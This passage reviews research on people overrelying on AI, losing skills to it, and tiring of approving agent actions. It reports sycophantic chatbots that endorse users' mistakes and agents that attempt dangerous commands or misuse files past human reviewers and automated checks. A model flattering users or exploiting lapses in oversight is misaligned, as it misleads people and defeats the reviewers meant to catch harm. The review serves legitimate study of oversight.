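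Word shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, with no sign that the increase was limited to correct answers. Scores for each step left agreement unchanged but made people check less. They opened a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%. None of the displays improved accuracy. The researchers suggest that people may have judged the answer from the scores instead of looking for outside evidence.

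Those scores came from a model that was often overconfident, so the experiment tested weak signals as well as the displays. People can use a confidence score well if it is informative and they find out quickly whether the AI was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge 50 AI answers each, with the AI's stated confidence as the only useful clue, and told them after each judgement whether the AI had been right. In the group with an overconfident AI, people at first judged 62% of its wrong answers to be right. By the last ten trials, they did so for only 19%, and they recognised 92% of its right answers.

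Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation:

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c)).

Here c is the AI's stated confidence, v is the person's estimate that the AI is right, b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly the person responds to its confidence. Someone who accepts the AI's stated confidence as accurate has b = 0 and w = 1, so v equals c. If the AI is right only half the time when it claims 75% confidence, a person can correct for this by lowering b to about −1.1. After each answer, the person adjusts b and w in proportion to the gap between v and the outcome, so an error made with high confidence changes their view more than one made with low confidence.

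The correction has limits. When high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern. The task was also far easier than most work, because the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly.

Without feedback, people may not notice even extreme unreliability. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a series of reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, and one that was always right, 67%. When they did not see the correct answers, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, but the researchers regard the two as equally persuasive in that condition.

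Participants relied heavily on the assistant from the beginning and pulled back only when they saw it fail. Conversations were also much more persuasive than a single line stating the AI's answer, so a chat interface may itself encourage reliance, whether or not the advice is good.

### Flattery and false confidence

A model can also encourage overreliance by agreeing excessively with users even when they are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. Flattering the participant was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion in the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed.

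For *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues built two chatbots to help 24 beginners repair faulty machine-learning models. One affirmed the beginners' mistaken ideas, and the other corrected them. With the affirming chatbot, participants corrected fewer of their misconceptions, spent more time following unhelpful advice and did worse at the task. Yet 71% noticed no difference between the chatbots, and participants rated both equally helpful and reliable.

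The chatbots differed in accuracy as well as manner, since a chatbot that endorses a user's mistake gives a wrong answer. Reducing flattery therefore also reduces errors. The beginners who used the more critical chatbot did better because it gave them better advice, and perhaps also because it prompted them to question their own ideas.

Flattery can mislead even a careful user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically how this happens when an AI chooses examples that fit the user's theory instead of examples that represent the world. Suppose a clerk thinks there is a 50% chance that a supplier has started charging for delivery on every order. She asks an AI agent for some recent invoices, and it picks three with delivery charges. If she assumes it picked them at random, and such an invoice is twice as likely if her theory is true as if it is false,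 each one doubles the odds. After three invoices the odds are 8 to 1, and she is 89% sure. She is misled despite reasoning soundly, because the agent picked invoices that fit her theory.

Flattery also affects judgements that have no simple factual answer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 participants in total, in which people in a personal dispute became more convinced that they were right after a flattering reply. Some of the disputes were hypothetical, and in those, most outside observers had judged the participants to be in the wrong.

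Training can change how much a model flatters. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, because the update had made the model too sycophantic. As *Invisible Saboteurs* recounts, OpenAI blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it said had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The episode is evidence that developers can make flattery worse by accident and undo the change. It doesn't show how far they can reduce flattery below its usual level, or how much overreliance would fall if they did.

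False confidence has a similar source. Developers often train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer answers that sound certain. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) gives this as one reason models sound so sure. A developer could instead reward a model for expressing doubt when it is likely to be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend research on such rewards and on ways of collecting feedback that do not favour confident answers. Better-calibrated language would give users better information about how reliable an answer is, but the experiments with medical questions and dots suggest the benefit would still depend on the display and on feedback.

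### Testing for overreliance before release

A developer that can predict how much a new model will mislead its users can correct the problem before release. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that measuring overreliance should become central to how developers build and deploy language models, but that the usual experiments are poorly suited to the task. In those experiments, a person receives one piece of advice and accepts or rejects it. Someone writing a report with a chatbot, by contrast, may take its outline, reject some of its facts, rewrite some of its sentences and absorb its framing of the problem.

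For such cases, they propose that researchers compare the user's draft with the final text to see how much of the AI's wording remains, or track how suggestions early in a conversation shape later decisions. For factual work, researchers could insert errors and plot how often people rely on the AI against how often it is right. If users rely on it equally for subjects where it is right 95% of the time and subjects where it is right 60% of the time, they cannot tell when to trust it. Records of how often people open sources would add evidence about whether they check the AI's answers.

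For open-ended advice, Ibrahim and colleagues would count someone as overreliant if they relied on the AI and did not get the result they wanted. This definition makes overreliance on career advice measurable after a few months, but it also counts bad luck as overreliance. A person can carefully check excellent advice, follow it, and still not get the job.

These proposals are possible measures, but they include no standard procedure or pass mark for testing a new model. A workable test would need both, as well as human participants, who would make it slower and more expensive than the automated tests developers run on every version. OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance avoid that expense by scoring the model's replies. A developer could similarly score how often a model endorses a user's mistake or states a wrong answer with certainty. Such scores would be useful for comparing versions,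 but they would not measure how users respond, and the word-shading result shows that users may respond to a sensible-looking feature in the opposite way from what its designers expect.

### Technical limit or lack of incentive?

The evidence suggests that engineering reduces overreliance without eliminating it, so overreliance does not meet the test for a risk beyond engineering. When answers came with links, people accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones, though they still accepted 68% of the wrong ones. More informative approval screens also helped.

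The experiments indicate which remedies are limited by technology and which by weak incentives, though not exactly how much of the remaining overreliance each obstacle explains. Vendors have little commercial reason to resist adding links, and many products already provide them. When the AI gave a right answer without an explanation, adding links raised people's rating of how well it had justified the answer from 2.6 to 4.5 out of 7. Links added only about 11 seconds to a question when the AI was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong, so people spent the extra time mostly where they needed it. It is therefore hard to blame vendors for the overreliance that remains with links, though users' own incentives may explain some of it. Participants received the same pay whether or not they were right, and in the maze experiments a larger bonus for correct answers reduced overreliance.

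Designs that slow people down are harder to sell. People in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment found the forcing designs more complex. They also gave them lower ratings for trust and preference, but those differences could have been due to chance. Bo and colleagues' participants found all three forms of modified advice less helpful than ordinary advice. When the AI left the answer implicit, they spent nearly twice as long on their estimates, relative to their first attempt. In the experiment on writing plans, a vendor who chose features by customer ratings would have picked the what-if questions, which people rated as more helpful even though that group accepted the most faulty plans.

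Unpopularity only partly explains why vendors leave out forcing designs. Results also vary so much between tasks that even a vendor who ignored ratings could not be confident a forcing design would work. One would want to see the same design succeed in several kinds of real work before blaming vendors for leaving it out.

Incentives probably matter most for flattery and false confidence, which user ratings and common benchmarks can reward. Customers may not correct the problem by switching products, since most of the beginners did not notice that flattery was harming their work. But they rated the more critical chatbot just as highly, so a developer might be able to reduce flattery without losing users. The study had only 24 participants, so that finding needs a larger test.

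The clearest technical limit is the lack of quick feedback. People learned to discount an overconfident AI when they saw the correct answer after each of its responses, but a product can't show them an answer that nobody knows yet. At the invoice firm, a supplier who is underpaid will soon complain, but one who is paid twice may say nothing. The clerks would then learn to catch underpayments but keep approving duplicates, unless the firm audited its payments and the vendor passed the results to the clerks who had approved them.

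## Can product design prevent deskilling?

Product design can help people learn a skill while they use AI. In the most direct test, an AI tutor that gave hints avoided most of the harm to learning that a plain chatbot caused. There is much less evidence that any design preserves a skill people already have while AI does the work. A clerk who learns when to doubt an AI agent relies on it more appropriately, but she may still forget how to match an invoice herself. The usual remedy is regular work without AI, which a developer can make easier but only an employer or a regulator can require.

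### Three losses that look alike

An experienced clerk may lose the skill of matching invoices, and a new one may never learn it. Even if its clerks remain competent, the firm can lose knowledge if nobody remembers how the whole process fits together, as in Microsoft's example of "organizational knowledge loss".

The firm cannot see any of these losses while the agent is running, because it sees only what the clerk and the agent achieve together. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, cite earlier experiments in which AI improved people's business writing or helped consultants with no technical background do data science. The improvement disappeared when people worked without AI again. They had not become worse, but their assisted results showed little about what they could do alone.

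Each loss needs a different test. To find out whether an experienced clerk has lost a skill, the firm must compare her unaided performance with her earlier results. A new clerk has no earlier results, so the firm has to compare her with people who learned the job without AI. To find out whether the organisation has lost knowledge, the firm would have to switch off the agent for a whole department and see whether payments still go out.

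Few organisations do any of this, so nobody knows how common the losses are. AI incident databases help little, because a skill that fades over two years causes no incident until someone needs it. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) tried to anticipate such risks instead. They gave a language model, GPT-4o mini, descriptions of 2,078 computer-based job tasks from a US government database and asked for up to five ways an AI agent could cause harm in each.

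The model wrote 8,356 scenarios, of which 21.3% were about "capability erosion", second only to mistaken actions by the agent. Of the capability erosion scenarios, 97% involved agents that assist workers rather than replace them.

These percentages describe what a language model wrote, and La Malfa and colleagues warn against reading them as estimates of how often the risks occur. Forty-five workers rated a sample of scenarios from their own occupations as plausible, with an average score of 4.03 out of 5, but plausible events can be rare. The 97% also results partly from how the categories are defined, since an agent that replaces a worker leaves nobody in the job to lose the skill.

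Of the 1,782 scenarios about capability erosion, 1,420 describe workers who stop questioning or checking the agent, which is closer to overreliance or oversight fatigue than to deskilling. The other 362 make up 4.3% of the whole collection. The collection is still useful as a list of situations for employers to look into, and as a reminder that people can lose their skills while still doing the job.

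### Doctors who got used to AI

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skills to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, but used it only on some days. The researchers could therefore compare the doctors' unaided work in the three months before the AI arrived and the three months after.

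The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI was introduced to 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. With AI, the rate was 25.3%. Comparing only the days with and without AI would therefore suggest that the system improved detection by about 3 points, although the doctors had found adenomas more often before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials have overstated the benefit of AI in this way, because the doctors in the unaided group had also become used to it.

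The study cannot establish that AI caused the drop. Every centre introduced the system, so there was no comparison group of doctors working without it over the same months. Other things also changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that this heavier workload could have lowered the detection rate. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. The drop was also largest at the centres that started with the highest rates, so part of it may be regression to the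 mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

The number of examinations supports Osmani's point about habits. The doctors carried out at least 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, so they had hardly stopped practising. If the AI did cause the drop, they had probably become used to waiting for its marks, or took less care when it was off. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when they had AI. A habit like that might disappear faster once the AI is removed than a lost skill could be rebuilt.

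*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate was 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. Among the six experienced doctors, it changed little, from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%. Neither group's rate after AI differed reliably from its rate before.

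Pedersen and colleagues suggest the two results are compatible. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The decline in Poland may therefore have been temporary.

However, the Norwegian result is less reassuring than it sounds. For the experienced doctors, the true change could plausibly be anything between a small improvement and a drop from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the drop in Poland. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and normal progress during the nearly year and a half between their first and last phases could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

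Other evidence is just as hard to interpret. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection rates held steady after AI was introduced. But doctors may have improved over those years for many other reasons, which could have hidden a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, relies on the Polish study alone for evidence of lost unaided skill and concludes that the research does not establish how large or lasting such effects are. It is too early to say whether AI makes experienced doctors worse at their jobs.

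### Programmers who learn with AI

The evidence on learning a new skill is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign people to learn it with or without AI. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant, which would write the complete solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

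Anthropic, which supported the research, reports that programmers who used AI scored 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who worked by hand. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been due to chance. The largest gap was on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, the skill a programmer most needs when reviewing an AI's work.

Shen and Tamkin think the people who worked without AI learned more because they made more mistakes and had to fix them. If so, an assistant that prevents every error also removes some of that practice.

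The researchers also watched recordings of everyone's screen, and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it to write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
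| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for the code first, then questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored almost as well as the group without AI and were slightly faster on average. This is encouraging for designers because it suggests that the harm comes from handing over the work rather than from having an assistant. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. The groups, of two to seven people each, are also too small to rank.

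Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so the trial could not measure whether the gap would last. It might close once people had used the library for a few months, or widen if they kept handing the work to AI. The participants were also learning a new tool, so the result does not apply to programmers who already know their tools.

### Students and their tutors

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) describes a school experiment in Turkey that compared two chatbot designs, both based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the term's mathematics, some students practised with their textbooks and notes, some with a chatbot much like ordinary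 ChatGPT, and some with a tutoring chatbot that had safeguards and gave hints.

When the students lost access, those who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had one. The tutor's safeguards removed most of this harm. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had used the plain chatbot as a "crutch" during practice.

This experiment is the best evidence that product design matters, because both chatbots used the same model and the students could not choose between them. It shows that a developer can avoid most of the damage, but not that a chatbot can help students learn more than they would from a textbook. It also studied learning over only a few sessions, and the students had no established skill to lose.

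Later trials of AI tutors have had mixed results. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors at an American university. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that eight weeks with Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move the same student to about the 60th percentile.

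The Sierra Leone trial tested Google's own product, and the stronger students gained most. Teachers led the sessions, which may have mattered as much as the software, since a teacher can insist that students try a problem before asking for help. The two trials differ in too many other ways to isolate the teachers' effect, but they show that calling a product a "tutor" does not make it safe for learning, and that a school cannot assume it will get the same good result as another setting.

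Doctors in training may also benefit from AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies. But their study looked back at the records of only six doctors, and the less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial kept no reliable improvement after the AI was removed.

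### What a developer can build

The experiments support one kind of product design, in which the learner does part of the work. A tutor can give a hint before an answer, and a coding assistant can explain a concept and leave the code to the user. Anthropic notes that its Claude Code has learning and explanatory modes and that ChatGPT has a study mode. Shen and Tamkin did not test any of these modes, so the evidence for them comes from people who chose to ask for explanations and from the hints in the Turkish experiment.

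These modes can't help people who switch them off. A student who wants the answer can open another chatbot, and a programmer with a deadline will probably choose the mode that writes the code. Shen and Tamkin's participants knew that a quiz was coming, but the researchers had also told them to work as fast as they could, and 12 of the 24 people in the table fell into the three patterns with the lowest scores. Workers usually face deadlines too, but have no quiz to prepare for.

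Developers can also let users choose whether and when to see an AI's output, so that they can work unaided first, as Mitchell and colleagues propose. This would suit someone who wants to keep a skill and has the time, but it would do little for a clerk whose manager counts the invoices she processes.

For experienced workers, the most promising feature may be scheduled practice. The invoice firm's vendor could hide the agent's match on one invoice in twenty, let the clerk find her own, and then show her both. She would get regular practice on real work with quick feedback, and the firm would get a record of her unaided performance.

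The vendor could build this in a few weeks, but the firm would have to set aside staff time for it every day. A clerk who handles 200 invoices a day would match ten of them by hand. If each of those takes six minutes instead of one, she needs an extra 50 minutes. Her manager has to cut her other work by that much, or she will rush the practice.

| Remedy | What the developer supplies | What the deployer supplies | Evidence |
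|---|---|---|---|
| Hints before answers | The tutor and its rules | A rule against using other chatbots for the same work | Removed most of the harm in the Turkish experiment |
| Modes that explain or require an attempt | The mode, perhaps on by default | Deadlines that leave time to use it | Indirect, from programmers who chose to work this way |
| Scheduled unaided work | A switch, a timetable and feedback | Working hours and cover for slower output | Little direct evidence for AI |
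| Tests without AI | The test and a record of scores | Time, a standard to meet and retraining for those who fall below it | Can detect a loss but does not prevent one |

A vendor can easily build a test that clerks take without AI, but only the firm can decide what score is good enough and what happens to a clerk who falls below it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to evaluate performance. Clerks who fear for their jobs may practise for the test or object to it.

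Proposals for medicine also depend on the employer. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals schedule periods of work or simulation without AI, and audit doctors' performance with and without it separately. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that employers rotate people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task.

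The Polish centres were in effect already doing something similar, because they switched the AI on and off by date. Doctors did nearly half of the examinations after its arrival without it, yet their unaided performance still fell. If AI caused the decline, time without it is not enough to prevent deskilling. Hospitals may also need to tell doctors how well they are doing on days without AI, so that the doctors notice when they have started to look less carefully.

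Nobody has yet compared differently designed products over months to see whether any of them preserves an existing skill. Until someone does, it is too early to say that product design cannot help, but firms have no good reason to rely on a product feature to keep their staff in practice.

### Flying by hand

Aviation has long dealt with this problem. Autopilots fly most of a modern airline flight, but pilots must be able to take over when one disconnects. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned in a safety alert that continuous use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft from a dangerous state. It encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, for example when their workload was low, and to include manual flying in training.

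The alert was advisory. It made no recommendations to autopilot makers, because pilots can already switch an autopilot off. Pilots needed an airline policy that allowed them to do so on ordinary flights, and simulator time for situations too dangerous to practise with passengers.

There is reasonable evidence that practice helps people keep their skills. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. Budzyń and colleagues, in their reply to letters about the Polish research, cite this study as a sign that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. But the study compared pilots who already had different jobs, so other differences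 between long-haul and short-haul flying may have contributed to the result.

Another study suggests that hand-flying practice may be aimed at the wrong skill. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. More time at the controls alone would not necessarily address this. Likewise, the invoice firm's clerks may need to practise judging whether a charge is normal more than looking up order numbers.

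It is harder to tell whether the FAA's policy worked. In 2016 the US transport department's inspector general reported that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. Without that information, nobody could tell whether pilots were practising more or flying better. Compliance with the minimum-shift rule for American nuclear reactor operators is easy to check, but a quiet shift in the control room may not exercise the skills needed in an emergency.

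AI vendors, like autopilot manufacturers, are limited in preventing deskilling mostly by their lack of authority over how customers organise work. An autopilot manufacturer cannot change an airline's rosters, and an airline under pressure to save fuel and avoid small errors has some reason to prefer the autopilot to flying by hand. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) places deskilling in the last stage of working with AI, after an organisation has used a system for a long time. By then the vendor has usually done most of its design work, and the remaining choices concern hours, staffing and training.

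### Which skills are worth keeping

People are right to give up some skills. Van de Sande and colleagues describe what happened in Poland as possible "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise one part of a task less because a tool does it reliably, and focus more on other parts. A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for growths might spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel surface, or on deciding which growths matter. The researchers compare this with calculators and autopilots, and argue that it becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

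Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends partly on how often the AI is available. Take the Polish result at face value, so that doctors who are used to AI find adenomas in 6 percentage points fewer patients when they work without it. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. If doctors with AI really do find 8.1 points more than they used to, overall detection improves as long as they have it for more than

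loss ÷ (loss + gain) = 6.0 ÷ (6.0 + 8.1) = 43%

of examinations. But if those trials compared AI with doctors who had already slipped by 6 points, the true gain over the old standard is only 2.1 points, and the threshold rises to 74%. A hospital whose AI almost never fails would pass either test. On the Polish centres' own figures, however, doctors found fewer adenomas even with AI than they had before it arrived, so no amount of availability would make up for the loss. A hospital therefore needs to know its results with AI, without it, and from before it was introduced.

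People need some skills to judge the AI's work, as well as for when the AI is unavailable. Shen and Tamkin's quiz had no questions that required writing code, partly because an AI query or a web search easily corrects mistakes in the exact wording of a command. It tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which people need to supervise an AI that writes code. Programmers who forget a command's exact wording can still review code, as long as they can tell when it is wrong.

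Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people are expected to authorise. This difference makes judgement more important, but it does not justify preserving every skill that AI replaces. If a second, independent system can check the agent's work more reliably than a clerk can, the main reason to keep the clerk in practice is that she may have to do the work when both systems are down.

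The clerk may also value her skill for reasons that do not matter to the firm. The firm can buy a backup system, but if she has to find another job, her new employer may expect her to match invoices by hand. An accounting trainee who never learns the basic work may also find it harder to learn the advanced work that builds on it. A firm that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to invest too little in practice for its workers.

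The decision is easier to reverse while some people still have the skill. If the invoice firm decides that most of its clerks don't need to match invoices by hand, it could keep two clerks in regular practice and have them write down how they handle unusual cases. Those two could process the most urgent payments during an outage and teach the others if the firm changed its mind.

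## Can oversight fatigue be engineered away?

Engineers can remove much of the reviewing that wears people out. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. There is much less evidence that any design keeps people attentive to the requests that still reach them. Someone must also supervise the check, and that person has even fewer failures to find.

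### Why reviewers miss things

Psychologists began studying the problem during the Second World War, because radar operators on long watches were missing signals. In a 1948 test, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. Within about half an hour, they began to miss more of the double steps. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching a quiet display comes from this research.

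Reviewers also miss more problems when problems are rare, whether or not they are tired. People who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for a particular kind of object. People missed about 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

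Approval prompts add two further difficulties. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research showing that people pay less attention to warnings as they are repeated, and monitor automation less closely when busy with something else. A programmer answering a prompt is usually in the middle of other work.

The choice of remedy depends on the cause. A break may help a tired clerk at the invoice firm, but even a rested clerk will tend to overlook duplicate payments if they come up only once a month.

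Airports have a technical remedy for the rarity of weapons in baggage. Software in some X-ray machines inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. Screeners therefore see far more weapons than passengers bring, and they learn at once when they have missed a test image. Their supervisors also get a detection rate, which they couldn't calculate from ordinary bags because nobody knows what the screener overlooked.

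The invoice firm's vendor could similarly plant a few false duplicates among each clerk's 200 daily prompts, as long as the software ensured that no money left the account. Planted prompts would take some time away from real ones, and clerks might learn to recognise them. Anthropic planted only one command per tester, to measure attention, so its experiment can't show whether regular planting would keep reviewers alert.

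### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired its testers through a research company, and they worked in a coding environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Approving the one dangerous command in each session did no damage, because the experimenters had changed only the text of the prompt.

The testers refused 13.6% of the 1,053 commands and the automated check blocked 89%, but the two rarely disagreed in the testers' favour.

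| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check caught but only 5% of those it missed, so they did worst on the commands where a second reviewer would have been most useful. Perhaps the commands that got past the check also looked less alarming to a person.

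Fatigue explains only a small part of the testers' failure. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Even if a better design had kept the testers as alert as at the start, they would have approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. The low stakes probably account for some of that, and some testers may have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from their usual work.

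The decline is less certain than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than tracking the same people as they tire. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised when the command appeared. If it didn't, the late group may contain more people who click quickly, because they get through 50 prompts sooner. It also doesn't give the number of testers in each group, so the margin of error is hard to judge. The decline probably didn't happen because late commands were harder to recognise, since the check's success rate stayed flat however long the session was.

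Anthropic published these results when it announced that the check would become the default for several of its plans, so independent replication would be valuable. But the gap is so wide that the check would probably also outperform hurried users in real work.

Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, though less clearly. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen their mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks and caution. Flagged sessions are also not a representative sample of everyday work.

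In March 2026, Anthropic said that switching to the check was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approves every action. It reported that the check had missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that its agent had attempted in employees' real sessions, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 were included because an employee had refused them, so people can evidently catch such actions when they are paying attention. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

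Users approve 97% of individual permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans their agents present for whole tasks. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they noticed a danger, and a plan contains more to disagree with than a single prompt does. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with an occasional question about the whole task than with a stream of questions about its steps.

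### Why people stop reading prompts

Many users turn off permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks altogether or told the agent not to ask again about a system command. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks bypassed.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* documents some of the resulting damage. It analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files and lists failures of user review as a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to make a sensible decision. A few reports involved both problems.

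In about three-quarters of these cases, the user had already given up reviewing. The proportion may be different among users generally, because people who complain in public are not a representative sample. But a more informative screen can't help someone who no longer sees it. The researchers say users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

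Software practitioners gave similar reasons in *Let the Agent Do It?*, which combined 18 interviews with a survey. Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The researchers think this is probably an underestimate because people were describing their own behaviour. A possibly overlapping 20.6% said they approved requests by default.

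One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. A third said that, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, they read nothing.

In the survey, 76.6% of respondents also said they look more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This selectivity would be a sensible way to ration attention if prompts made dangerous requests obvious. But when a prompt shows a routine-looking command and hides its effect, a selective reader may skip a dangerous request.

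There is also field evidence that reviewers change with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The sample covers 11,429 reviews over seven months. The average approval rate rose from 30.1% in each person's early reviews to 36.8% in their late ones. Reviewers also put less effort into comments, while submissions waited longer in the queue.

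Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload explains the higher approval rate better than improved agents or well-founded trust in them. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period, the typical AI submission did not get smaller, and the rise remained after they controlled for the date. The falling effort and longer queues support their reading, but none of these measures shows whether more faulty code got through.

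### Approving more, interrupting more

Anthropic's data on how people use its agent support a more favourable view of experienced users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with roughly 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. But interruptions also increase with experience, from about 5% of the agent's work steps to about 9%.

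Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners approve each action, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, someone who stops reading prompts may be using their attention better.

Being able to interrupt an agent is plausibly enough protection against ordinary mistakes. If the agent starts editing the wrong part of a program, the user can stop it and undo the edit. But it is poor protection against a command that deletes a database, because the deletion may finish before anyone reacts.

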